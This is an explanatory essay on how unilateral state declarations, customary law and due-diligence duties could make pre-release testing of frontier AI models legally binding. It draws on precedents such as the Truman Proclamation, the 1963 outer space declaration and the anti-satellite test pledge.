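# How binding norms for advanced AI could form through unilateral state declarations

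## How states can become bound without signing a treaty

States can owe one another legal duties that are not in any treaty. Suppose a foreign ministry publishes this sentence on its website: "We will not allow a developer in our country to release a frontier AI model before independent experts have tested it for dangerous capabilities." The government has signed nothing, and no other government has responded. The statement might bind the state immediately, as a promise. It might instead become one small piece of evidence for a rule that binds nearly every state some years later. Or it might remain a statement of policy, which the next government can drop without breaking any legal duty. Which of these happens depends on the statement's wording, what the government intended, and what other states later do and say.

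Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary two years later, so a duty to test frontier models would cover a changing set of systems. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little step-by-step human direction. Someone can start an agent in one country and have it act on computers in another, which is one reason agents are a matter for international law as well as national regulators.

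### The sources of international law

Because no parliament legislates for all states, lawyers accept a proposed rule as international law if at least one of a set of recognised "sources" supports it. Crawford's *Sources of International Law* treats the scattering of these sources as a sign of how decentralised international law-making is.

The usual list of the sources of international law is Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states. It directs the judges to apply treaties, custom, and general principles of law, with court decisions and the writings of leading scholars as subsidiary aids. The list dates from the 1920 Statute of the Court's predecessor, and the Court still treats the first three as the primary sources (International Court of Justice, 2019).

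A treaty binds only the states that join it, but customary law also binds states that took no part in forming the rule. The exception is a state that persistently objected while the rule was taking shape. A custom can also apply only among a particular group of states. A promise by a single state can create legal obligations too, although Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice does not mention such promises.

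### Customary law and its two elements

The standard modern guide to identifying customary rules is the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The Commission is a body of legal experts under the UN General Assembly that codifies international law and promotes its development. It adopted the sixteen conclusions after six years of work. They are not a treaty, and the General Assembly took note of them in *Identification of customary international law* (2019) without enacting them as law. Their authority comes from the Commission's mandate, its thoroughness and, by its own account, above all how states receive its work.

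The test for a rule of customary international law is whether there is "a general practice that is accepted as law". The practice is what states do, and the acceptance, which lawyers call opinio juris, is their belief that the law requires or permits it. The International Law Commission says each element must be looked for separately. Rolling out a red carpet for a visiting head of state, for example, is mere usage, because states don't do it out of a belief about the law. If states hold such a belief but there is no matching practice, the Commission calls it "mere aspiration".

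Two decisions of the International Court of Justice that the Commission cites show that a claim of custom can fail for lack of either legal conviction or supporting practice. In the 1960 case, Portugal claimed a right to move troops and armed police across Indian territory to its enclaves, arguing that the authorities had always given permission. The Court found that permission the authorities were free to refuse did not prove a duty to grant it. In 1996 the Court considered whether custom specifically prohibited the use of nuclear weapons. It found that a legal conviction against their use was beginning to form, but that the practice of deterrence was still strong enough to prevent a rule from forming.

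Some writers have proposed identifying custom from state practice alone or legal conviction alone, or giving one much more weight than the other. According to the International Law Commission, neither states nor courts have adopted such theories. The Commission does allow the two elements to be examined in either order, so an investigator may start with a text that seems to express a widespread legal conviction and then check whether states behave accordingly. A custom built on declarations would have to be identified this way.

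#### What counts as practice

State practice can come from any branch of government and can include statutes, court rulings, ministers' orders, military activity, and administrative guidance to private companies. The International Law Commission gives more weight to the practice of central government than to that of a federation's units, and considers everything a state has done on the matter. If a ministry declares that testing is essential but the regulator waives it, the inconsistency may reduce the weight of that state's practice. The way officials apply a law can also matter more than its text.

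Companies' conduct does not count as practice that can create customary law. If every leading AI developer tested its models before release for its own reasons, the testing would not create a customary rule. It would matter only indirectly, to the extent that governments endorsed it or reacted to it. A government's secret conduct does not count either, because other states must know of a practice before it can contribute to custom.

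What states say can count as practice, not only what they do. The International Law Commission reports that this view is now generally accepted, although some lawyers have disagreed. It adds that practice may at times consist entirely of verbal acts, such as diplomatic protests, and it ranks no form of practice above another in the abstract. Declarations can therefore count as practice, but the Commission also remarks that statements are often more useful as expressions of legal belief. One document can be evidence of both practice and legal belief, provided the investigator assesses each separately.

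Inaction is harder to interpret than action because it counts as evidence of a binding norm only when a state deliberately holds back. For example, most states would comply with a rule against releasing untested frontier models simply because they have no company able to build one, so their compliance would be almost worthless as evidence.

#### What counts as acceptance as law

Opinio juris requires a state to act out of a sense of legal right or obligation under customary law. The International Law Commission excludes motives of courtesy, convenience and political expediency, as well as obedience to domestic law or to a treaty as such. A government that requires AI testing because voters demand it, a trading partner insists, or an earlier parliament passed a statute is therefore not acting from opinio juris.

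Evidence that a state acts from a sense of legal right or obligation can come from public statements, official publications, government legal opinions, diplomatic letters, national court judgments, treaty provisions and states' handling of resolutions at international meetings. The clearest evidence is an express public statement that customary law permits, prohibits or requires the conduct. A government that tests AI models and says international law obliges it to do so therefore contributes far more to a customary rule than one that only tests them. A state can also cancel the effect of its own practice by declaring at the time that no such rule exists.

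Considered statements usually carry more weight than casual remarks, and statements by senior ministers may carry more than those by junior officials. Conduct that burdens a state or goes against its clear interests is more likely to reflect a belief that the law requires it. Support for a duty to test would therefore be more persuasive from a country with many AI developers than from a country with none.

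Other states' silence can also be evidence of acceptance if it meets two conditions set out by the International Law Commission. First, the circumstances must have called for a reaction, typically because the practice affected the silent state's rights or interests. Second, that state must have been able to react, which requires knowledge of the practice and enough time and capacity to respond. A small foreign ministry with no AI specialist may therefore leave other states' position papers unanswered without having agreed to anything in them.

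#### How general, and for how long

The practice must be "sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent". No fixed number of states is required. The International Law Commission does not expect every state to take part, but it looks for participants that represent the different interests and regions involved, and it gives particular attention to the states most involved in the activity. More practice is needed when the occasion for it arises often. A rule about diplomacy needs broad practice because all states conduct diplomacy. Since few states are home to frontier developers, a rule about testing advanced AI might rest on fewer instances, so long as other states generally accepted it as law.

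State practice counts as consistent if it is nearly uniform, even with some lapses. In a 1951 fisheries case, the International Court of Justice refused to recognise a ten-mile limit as a general rule because some states had adopted it and others used different limits. Breaches weaken a supposed rule less than rival rules do, because when a state breaks the rule and then denies it, or pleads an exception within the rule, its defence tends to confirm that the rule exists.

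A new customary rule can form quickly. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment of 1969, the Court held that a short period does not in itself prevent one from forming, and the International Law Commission notes that custom has sometimes developed rapidly in space law and the law of the sea. The newness of frontier AI is therefore not a legal obstacle. But some time must pass for a general practice to emerge, and the Commission rejects the idea of "instant custom". Even if a hundred governments published identical statements about testing on the same afternoon, an investigator would still have to ask whether a settled practice existed.

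### Three kinds of statement

Governments speak about AI in several legal registers, and much confusion comes from hearing one as another.

A national legal position is a state's official published statement of what it thinks existing international law requires in some field. One on AI might read: "International law already obliges every state to take reasonable steps to have frontier models tested before release." The best-known examples, including a paper by the French Ministry of Armed Forces, concern cyber operations. In January 2024, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) gathered advice on writing these papers from officials of 19 states. The resulting compendium, *Developing a National Position on the Interpretation of International Law*, gives several reasons for publishing, including making a state's red lines known, preparing officials to classify and answer hostile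 operations, and helping to develop the law. UNIDIR says that positions can be evidence of a state's legal opinion or practice, and that they can contribute to new custom if widely adopted. The participants all came from governments that had already published a position, so the compendium is a better guide to why states publish than to what publication achieves.

A unilateral promise, by contrast, can create a new duty. Under the International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), declarations "publicly made and manifesting the will to be bound" may create legal obligations. Their force rests on good faith, so other states concerned may rely on a declaration and are entitled to require its maker to respect it. The standard example is France's 1974 announcement that it would end atmospheric nuclear tests, which the International Court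 of Justice held to be binding. An equivalent declaration on AI could read: "We undertake towards all states, as a legal obligation, to permit no release of an untested frontier model from our territory." It would bind only the state that made it, because under the Commission's ninth principle one state's declaration imposes no obligation on others.

In a political declaration, one or more states set out aims or commitments without intending to be legally bound. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, for example, the United States, China and more than two dozen other signatories affirmed that developers of frontier AI bear a particularly strong responsibility for its safety, and resolved to work together on the risks. A government that breaks such a commitment may be embarrassed, but it does not violate the law.

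Political declarations can still have legal effects later. The International Law Commission holds that a resolution of an intergovernmental conference cannot create custom by itself, whatever its title. But it may lead states to adopt a practice that they come to regard as obligatory, or contain wording from which lawyers can infer what states believe the law requires. Lawyers examine the exact wording, the negotiations, the degree of support and the explanations that governments gave when they adopted it. If governments only praise testing as good policy, their statements are weak evidence of a legal duty to test, even if many governments make them.

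The foreign ministry's sentence about independent experts does not fit neatly into any of these categories, but without further signs that the government meant to bind itself, it is safer to read it as political. It contains no claim about existing international law, so it is not a legal position. "We will not allow" could express a legal promise, but ministers use the same words for ordinary policy. The sentence would be evidence of opinio juris if it added "because international law requires it", and would be much more like a promise if it added "and we accept this as a legal obligation towards other states".

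### Binding and enforceable

A rule is binding on a state if breaking it is unlawful. It is enforceable if someone has a workable way to make the state comply or to impose consequences for a breach. The two are easy to confuse because national courts and police usually enforce binding rules. Between states, rules are often binding but not enforceable, since there is no world police force and the International Court of Justice can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

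In Nicaragua's case against the United States, for example, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the United States had violated customary rules against the use of force and against intervention, partly by supporting rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The judges relied on custom because a US reservation prevented them from applying the main multilateral treaties. The United States had already withdrawn from the proceedings, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment. The customary rules still bound the United States, even though Nicaragua had no means of enforcing them.

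When a state breaks a legally binding commitment, an injured state can demand that it stop and repair the damage. In some circumstances, the injured state can also respond with a countermeasure, an act without force that would otherwise be unlawful. A breach of a political declaration gives no such rights, but states can still apply plenty of lawful pressure, for instance by refusing to sell advanced chips. A government could therefore face worse consequences for ignoring a political declaration on testing than for breaking a customary duty to test.

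## The view that published legal positions add up to customary law

A government that publishes its view of the law usually hopes to influence it, and some lawyers think enough such statements can produce a customary rule within a few years. Zhang, in *Towards the Next "Grotian Moment"*, makes this argument about sovereignty in cyberspace. A "Grotian moment", named after the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, is a period in which customary law forms unusually fast because circumstances have changed and states broadly agree on a response. Zhang accepts that national positions on cyber sovereignty vary too much for states to codify them easily, but thinks custom can grow from the minimum they share. On this reasoning, states that could not agree on a treaty about testing frontier AI could each publish a legal position, and whatever the positions had in common might become law.

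The doctrine of custom leaves room for this view, because state practice need not come before opinio juris. Michael Wood, the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on custom, wrote in 2015 that states may come to accept that something ought to be the law before they begin to act on it. Panagis and Tzanakopoulos (2017), in *North Sea Continental Shelf*, also think it sensible not to require long usage where states have clearly expressed opinio juris. They add that no single state can veto a customary rule, even if the rule affects it more than it affects others.

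Courts have also been less strict in practice than their general statements suggest. According to Panagis and Tzanakopoulos, the International Court of Justice has rarely demanded proof of opinio juris as strict as it did in 1969, and has often inferred it from the practice itself or from scholarly opinion. In the *Tadić* case of 1995, which Wood quotes in a 2014 report to the International Law Commission, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reasoned that outsiders can seldom observe how troops behave in battle, and that the warring parties often spread false information about it. The judges therefore relied mainly on official statements, military manuals and court decisions. An advocate of a customary rule on AI could similarly argue that public statements may be the best evidence available, because governments and companies keep much of what they do with frontier models secret.

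### From a statement to a rule

Suppose a government publishes the position that international law obliges every state to have frontier models tested before release. It can repeat the claim in many other places. The International Law Commission mentions debates in international bodies, bills introduced in parliament, court pleadings, protests and replies to proposals for codification.

Other governments may then repeat the claim, qualify it or reject it. They do not all have to agree, since the International Law Commission looks for broad and representative acceptance with little or no objection. But qualifications narrow the rule, because only the part that states share can count. If one state insists on independent experts, a second accepts the developer's own tests and a third limits the duty to biological risks, all three have accepted at most some kind of testing for biological risks.

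Most governments will say nothing, so a lot depends on what their silence means. The International Law Commission takes its approach to silence from the 1951 fisheries case, in which Britain challenged the way Norway drew the lines enclosing its coastal waters. Norway had used the method since a decree of 1869. Britain, whose trawlers worked those waters, plainly had the reason and the means to react, but it made no formal protest until 1933. The judges took other states' failure to object as a sign that those states did not consider the method unlawful.

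Silence about a paper on AI testing would be harder to interpret. If the paper claimed that every state must test frontier models, silence from the United States and China would carry some weight, because the leading developers are there and the claim would require something of both states. It would require nothing practical of a state without such a developer. Silence is also better evidence of permission than of duty. If one state makes testing compulsory at home and nobody objects, this shows only that a state may do so. Silence would be some evidence of a duty only if a government protested that another state had broken international law by allowing the release of an untested model, and the accused state did not dispute the legal claim.

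States would also have to act on their statements. Legislatures would need to require tests, and regulators would need to block the release of untested models. A testing statute would count for more if the government linked it to customary law when introducing the bill, because, as the International Law Commission notes, legislation is most often the product of political choices.

At some point a court, a treaty conference or an expert body writes the rule down, which can change the law as well as record it. Panagis and Tzanakopoulos describe three ways a treaty text may come to match custom. The negotiators may write down an existing rule, their work may consolidate an emerging one, or states may later follow the text so widely, and with such legal conviction, that it becomes custom. Later governments and judges can also cite the text instead of surveying the practice of nearly two hundred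 states again.

### The continental shelf

The Truman Proclamation is the best example of a unilateral declaration that led to customary law. In 1945 international law divided the sea into territorial waters, which the coastal state controlled, and the high seas, which were open to all. On 28 September of that year, President Truman proclaimed US jurisdiction and control over the natural resources of the continental shelf next to the American coast, the part of the seabed that slopes gently away from land before dropping more steeply. There was little precedent for this claim apart from a 1942 treaty between Britain and Venezuela about the seabed of the Gulf of Paria.

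Other states soon copied the idea. Mexico made its own claim on 29 October 1945, and Argentina, Chile and other Latin American countries followed, according to *북해 대륙붕 사건* (이, 2020), a Korean commentary on the later court case. In 1947 Chile and Peru went further than Truman, claiming the water as well as the seabed out to 200 nautical miles. The United States and Britain protested, whereas Truman's narrower claim met no comparable resistance. The International Law Commission worked on the subject from 1949 to 1956, and its draft became the basis of the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf, which entered into force in 1964 after twenty-two states had joined.

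The International Court of Justice had to decide in 1969 how much of this had become custom. Oil and gas had been found under the North Sea, and Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to fix their seabed boundaries with West Germany by equidistance, using a line that is always equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. Because the German coast curves inwards, this would have cut Germany off from the middle of the sea. Article 6 of the convention prescribed equidistance unless the states agreed otherwise or there were "special circumstances". But Germany had signed the convention without ratifying it, so its neighbours argued, among other things, that the rule bound Germany as custom.

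Less than twenty-four years after Truman's proclamation, the judges accepted the core of the new law. They held that a coastal state automatically has rights over its shelf because of its sovereignty over the land, and that this rule was "quite independent" of the convention.

The judges refused to treat equidistance as custom, and Panagis and Tzanakopoulos explain why. The convention let states opt out of the boundary rule through reservations, which is odd for a rule that supposedly binds everyone. States that had joined the convention, or were about to, might have used equidistance only because of the treaty. Boundaries between coasts that face each other did not show what the law required for neighbours on the same coast. Nothing proved that the states drawing equidistant boundaries had felt legally obliged to do so. Germany had proclaimed in 1964 that it intended to ratify the convention,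 which it described as expressing the development of general international law. That did not bind Germany to the boundary rule, because the judges required a "very definite, very consistent course of conduct".

The refusal helped Germany obtain about 35,600 square kilometres of seabed in the negotiations that followed. Equidistance would have given it about 24,600.

Truman's declaration gave other governments an idea and wording to copy. Their claims then supplied the practice, and the International Law Commission and the 1958 conference defined the idea in law. Shared interest was a major factor throughout. The continental shelf accounts for almost 90 per cent of the value of minerals extracted from the seabed, and a coastal state that recognised its neighbour's claim strengthened the case for its own.

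### Outer space and "instant" custom

On 13 December 1963 the UN General Assembly, which then had 111 members, unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space. It provided that all states may explore space freely and that none may claim territory there. It also made states responsible for their companies' space activities, which would need government authorisation and continuing supervision. A duty on states to supervise AI developers would have a similar structure.

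The space lawyer Bin Cheng asked in a 1965 article, *United Nations Resolutions on Outer Space*, whether such resolutions could produce "instant" customary law. Cheng argued that custom has only one essential element, opinio juris, and that usage over time merely helps to prove it. On this view, a rule can become customary law as soon as every state clearly accepts it as law. The 1963 declaration on outer space offered some support for that outcome. The US delegation said that the principles reflected international law as UN members accepted it, and the Soviet Union undertook to respect them if the vote was unanimous. However, the declaration says only that states "should be guided by" the principles, which is weaker evidence that states accepted them as law.

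The theory has not won general acceptance, and the International Law Commission rejects it. The space case can be explained without the theory, because satellites had been crossing over other countries since Sputnik in 1957, before the declaration. Judge Manfred Lachs, dissenting in the North Sea cases, recalled that the launching states had not asked permission and the states below had not protested. In his view, this was how freedom of movement in space became law so quickly.

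It is harder to show that the declaration's duties, such as supervising companies, became custom before the 1967 Outer Space Treaty made the main principles binding on the states that joined. The declaration had supplied much of the treaty's wording and shown that the only two space powers could agree. Each had reason to agree, since it wanted to fly satellites over the other's territory and did not want the other to claim the Moon.

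### The pledge against anti-satellite missile tests

A more recent declaration has spread widely without becoming law. In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forcing the seven people on the International Space Station to shelter in their capsules. The following April, the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which are fired from the Earth's surface at an object in orbit. Canada made the same pledge in May, New Zealand in July, Germany and Japan in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). By October 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, most recently Costa Rica and Norway, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite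 Missile Tests* (2023).

The General Assembly backed the idea in December 2022 by 155 votes to nine, with nine abstentions (SpaceNews, 2023). The resolution is not legally binding (Foye and Rosa Hernández, *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*, 2022). Most of the states that voted for it never made the pledge themselves, which Sooi set out to explain in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*. The total also matters less here than the votes of the only four states that have destroyed a satellite in a direct-ascent test: the United States, Russia (including the Soviet Union before it), China and India. Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained, so only the United States has accepted the restraint.

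Even American restraint is weak evidence of a customary prohibition. The United States last destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2008, fourteen years before the pledge, so the pledge did not visibly change its behaviour. Panagis and Tzanakopoulos point out that states refrain from acting for many reasons, so inaction needs clear opinio juris to count towards a prohibition. The pledge does not provide it, because a promise to stop testing is not a claim that testing is already unlawful. Most of the other 36 states that made the pledge had no such missiles to test.

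The pledge still stood in October 2026, but only as policy. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, a commentary from that month, reports that Congress has never written it into law and that any administration could drop it. The commentary puts the number of states that have made the pledge at about three dozen, based on the 2023 count. In July 2026 the United States told a UN working group that it prefers voluntary rules for military activity in space and listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour, none of which mentioned the pledge. Two months later the United States acknowledged that it operates weapons in orbit, as CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026) reported. This does not break the pledge, which covers only one kind of test, but it worsens the conditions for new restraints.

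The American declaration produced a precise standard and a group of states willing to repeat it. Shared interest has not been enough to take that standard further. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) argues that banning tests that create debris would benefit every state active in space, which seems right. But Russia and China want a treaty against weapons in orbit, while Washington prefers rules about behaviour. On the Lowy Institute's reading, each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little that it values.

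### Are statements counted twice?

Critics of custom built on declarations suspect it of counting the same evidence twice. If sixty governments publish position papers on AI testing, a supporter of this view could count each paper as both state practice and opinio juris. The papers would then establish a customary rule on testing even though no government had tested an AI system.

Wood's 2015 report to the International Law Commission says that investigators should generally avoid "double counting", which means using the same act as evidence of both state practice and acceptance as law. The report quotes Hugh Thirlway, a leading writer on the sources of international law, who warned that letting one act serve as both elements would bring back the theory that custom has only one. Wood saw the rule against double counting partly as a safeguard against abstract statements creating law by themselves.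 The Commission's final conclusions of 2018 are slightly more permissive, since they let one document be used as evidence of both elements.

The advocates' best answer is to stop counting position papers as practice. They can treat the papers as evidence of opinio juris only, and look for practice in statutes, licensing decisions, orders to delay a release and protests about particular incidents. They lose little by doing so, because statements with practical effects can still count as practice. Truman's proclamation asserted control over a specific stretch of seabed, and anyone who wanted to drill there had to take notice. In a diplomatic protest, one state demands that another change its conduct. A paragraph in a position paper about what states in general ought to do has no comparable effect.

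Some lawyers would go further and let strong opinio juris make up for missing practice. Frederic Kirgis proposed such a "sliding scale" in 1987, which would also take into account how reasonable the proposed rule was. In *Kupreškić* (2000), the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested that humanitarian rules could emerge under the demands of humanity even where there was little practice. Wood rejected this approach in his 2014 report to the International Law Commission, which records that seven states, including China and Russia, had asked in 2013 for the same test in every field. An attempt to bind China and Russia on advanced AI through statements alone would therefore rely on a method they have already opposed, even if the danger might seem to justify it.

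The objection defeats the claim that papers can make custom by themselves, but papers may still start the process and shape the resulting rule.

### What the successes had in common

In both successful cases, the states that could carry out the activity supported the rule. The United States began the claims to the continental shelf, and both space powers accepted free passage for satellites. By contrast, only one of the four states that have run anti-satellite tests supports the pledge on such tests. As with early spaceflight, few states have the capability to develop frontier AI, so agreement among a handful of governments could largely establish a rule, but one or two of them could also easily impede it.

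The rules that became custom quickly were also rights or freedoms. Panagis and Tzanakopoulos argue that when a rule permits something, the practice itself can create a presumption of opinio juris, because a state that acts openly implicitly claims the right to do so. The presumption is weaker for duties. A testing requirement would burden the states with the leading developers without giving them a new resource or freedom. They might still accept it if each valued the other's testing enough to do its own, since an accident with a powerful model could harm people in several countries, much as debris threatens everyone's satellites. But the anti-satellite case suggests that a common danger may not be enough.

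Other states could also see the earlier practice, because governments published their seabed claims and satellites are hard to hide. AI testing, however, mostly takes place inside companies. In *Disruptive Technologies and the Need to Future Proof International Law*, Lubin asks how custom can form from state practice when trade secrets protect the technology, and how companies' design decisions might affect customary rules. Lubin also asks whether the states "specially affected" by a technology are its users or its potential victims. If potential victims count, almost every state has a stake in frontier AI, and the practice of two or three host countries would look less decisive.

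Finally, the court in 1969 accepted the simple rule that a coastal state owns the resources of its shelf, but refused a technical rule for drawing boundaries across it. States could agree on ownership long before they agreed on how to draw the boundaries. For frontier AI, a bare duty to have the most capable models tested before release could more plausibly become custom than any particular test, threshold or testing body, though it would leave governments free to disagree about almost everything that makes testing useful.

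## The view that existing duties already cover advanced AI and declarations spell them out

Some lawyers think a bare duty of this kind already exists. In their view, states have long owed one another general duties to prevent harm, and these apply to an AI developer just as they apply to a factory. A government that publishes a position on AI is then explaining what an old duty requires, which is much easier than helping to make a new rule. The Just Security essay *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* defends this view, arguing that international law is mostly neutral between technologies, so lawyers can adapt its general rules to AI through "evolutionary interpretation". It also warns that states negotiating an AI treaty might weaken standards that already bind them.

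The most important of these duties is due diligence, which obliges a state to take reasonable steps to stop activities under its jurisdiction from doing significant harm to other states. Lawyers disagree about whether it is a principle, a duty in its own right or a standard for judging how well a state performs its other duties. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, think a patchwork of older duties already requires states to act diligently in cyberspace. In their view, confusion about what due diligence is has created a false choice between a special rule for cyberspace and no duty of diligence there at all.

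### From a smelter to the climate

Due diligence grew out of disputes between neighbouring states. From the 1920s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged land across the border in Washington State. Arbitrators held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". Canada was therefore responsible for the conduct of the private company that owned the smelter. The arbitrators also limited the smelter's emissions, but only because Canada and the United States had agreed by treaty to let them decide how it should operate.

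The *Corfu Channel* case concerned two British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it found that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and that Albania should have warned approaching ships. It held in 1949 that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. The judges added that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that it knew what was happening there.

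In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The Court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. The state must pass suitable laws and enforce them vigilantly. It must also assess a project's likely effects beforehand if the project might do significant harm across the border. Five years later the Court found that Costa Rica had broken this duty by building a road along the Nicaraguan border without an assessment, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road did significant harm.

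On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the duty to climate change in an advisory opinion requested by the General Assembly. Advisory opinions do not bind states but carry a lot of weight, and this was only the fifth unanimous one in almost 80 years, according to the American Society of International Law. The court held that the duty covers damage that builds up from emissions all over the world, rejecting some states' argument that it covers only direct cross-border harm, like the smelter's fumes. It relied on its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which had already extended the duty to areas beyond any state's control. It also held that states can owe the duty even when many governments and companies contribute to the harm and each state's share is hard to work out.

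### What a diligent state has to do

The cases raise four questions about any state: what it knew, how serious the risk was, what it could do, and whether it took reasonable measures.

Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, apply two main duties to AI, and the state's knowledge matters differently under each. The *Corfu Channel* duty applies if the state knew, or should have known, that someone was using its territory to violate another state's rights. The no-harm duty, which they trace to *Trail Smelter* and similar disputes, applies as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, even from a lawful activity. They argue that a state cannot use AI's unpredictability as a defence, because everyone knows these systems may fail in situations unlike their training data.

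That argument is too broad, since it would mean that every government had been warned of almost any AI failure. A test result showing that a particular model can break into industrial control systems would be far better evidence of what a government knew. But if only test results counted, a government could stay ignorant by never asking for tests. The International Court of Justice largely closed this loophole in 2025 by holding that due diligence requires states to actively seek the scientific information they need to assess a risk.

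The seriousness of a risk depends on its probability and the size of the possible harm. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be severe. As Coco and Dias note, the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm also cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm. In August 2025 the Institut de Droit International (2025), a private association of international lawyers, adopted a similar definition for environmental risks in areas beyond national jurisdiction. Including low-probability risks makes it easier to apply the duty to frontier AI, because experts disagree most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

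In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that the standard a state must meet rises as its economy and capacity grow, and that states should use readily available technology to deal with a risk. A state without the resources to obtain or act on scientific information may be excused. For AI, this would place the heaviest burden on the few countries with frontier developers, especially those whose governments can already test models.

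The measures only have to be reasonable, because the duty concerns a state's conduct and does not require it to guarantee a result. The Court expects a national system of laws, administrative procedures and enforcement. For AI, Coco and Dias suggest this might include impact assessments throughout a system's life, independent audits and ways for a person to shut the system down. They offer these as examples of diligent behaviour and do not claim that every state must adopt all of them.

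A state that takes due care has not broken the duty, even if harm happens anyway. According to a United Nations note on the Commission's work, the ordinary rules on state responsibility do not cover such harm. The Commission dealt with it separately in its 2006 principles on sharing the loss. For AI, the questions of who pays and who is liable are still underdeveloped, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026).

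### Do precaution and human rights require regulation?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They begin by noting that experts disagree. In a 2022 survey, more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, while other experts see little danger. Druzin and colleagues then apply the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Finally, they argue that the human right to life turns this precaution into a duty to regulate.

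The uncertainty does not defeat the argument that existing duties already cover advanced AI. The International Court of Justice agreed in 2025 with an earlier ruling by the law of the sea tribunal that a state is not diligent if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks". The concern of a third of researchers probably counts as such an indication. But the Court set a stringent standard for climate change because the scientific evidence was strong. Where scientists still disagree about the danger, due diligence might require governments to investigate and prepare for it well before it requires them to stop anyone.

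It is less clear that precaution applies outside environmental law. Druzin and colleagues rely on treaties about chemicals and biotechnology, and on European Union judgments about public health, but they also cite authorities against their view in their footnotes. The appeal judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said in 1998 that the precautionary principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. The climate opinion has since made precaution a guide to what due diligence requires, but only for the environment.

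Even where the precautionary principle applies, it may permit regulation without requiring it. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that uncertainty "shall not be used" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures, which sounds like an obligation. Crawford reads the principle as a justification for precautionary rules. On that reading, it could help a government defend its AI restrictions in a trade dispute but would not force any government to adopt them. Druzin and colleagues also want to require developers to prove that their models are safe, although they concede that this version of the principle lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in *Pulp Mills*.

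The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that regulating AI for existential risk would sacrifice guaranteed benefits to avoid a speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle who nonetheless accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Sunstein's exception is a good policy reason to regulate, but it does not show that states have accepted a legal duty.

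Human rights law is a better basis for an obligation. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, holds that states must exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and that they can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights requires states to regulate dangerous activities, including their licensing and supervision, but its cases involved familiar local hazards, such as a waste site near homes. When Torres Strait islanders complained to the UN committee about rising seas, it considered dangers 10 to 15 years away. In 2022 it found that Australia had violated other rights of the islanders, but not their right to life. An AI catastrophe with no known date or probability would be an even harder case.

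Human rights duties may also not extend to people abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that a state can be responsible when activities inside its territory harm people outside it. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend jurisdiction in this way for greenhouse gas emissions. This limit matters less for human extinction than for smaller disasters, because a state that protects its own population from extinction also protects everyone else. But if a model killed thousands of people in another country, the victims might have no human rights claim against the state that allowed its release.

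The argument therefore gives reasonable support to a duty to investigate grave risks from AI and to have some legal means of controlling them. It does not specify which rules governments should adopt, a question Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave open.

### Can old custom be stretched to fit a new technology?

The international lawyer Ori Pomson, writing about cyber operations, objects to interpreting custom to fit a new field. He argues that custom, unlike a treaty, has no text to interpret, because it consists only of practice accepted as law. A lawyer who extends a customary rule because its purpose seems to fit a new problem is therefore adding something that states never accepted. Pomson would instead ask whether the earlier practice is relevant, and would count it only if the new activity does not differ from the earlier one in any significant way.

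This test comes from how international judges have treated precedents. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, which arose from a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the judges looked for precedents with "a close analogy" and set aside incidents that involved only one ship. In 2012 the International Court of Justice considered whether Italian courts could hear claims about German atrocities in the Second World War. It examined state practice on the conduct of armed forces during armed conflict and did not rely on the general practice on injuries caused by a foreign state.

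Pomson shows how the test works with blockades. A navy can capture a ship that breaches a blockade, but nobody can capture a packet of data, which will usually take another route. Practice on naval blockades therefore cannot establish the law on cutting off an enemy's internet traffic. But a state can give notice of a naval blockade by email, even though the duty to give notice is much older than email, because the means of communication never mattered. So the same body of old practice can be relevant to one question about a new technology and irrelevant to another.

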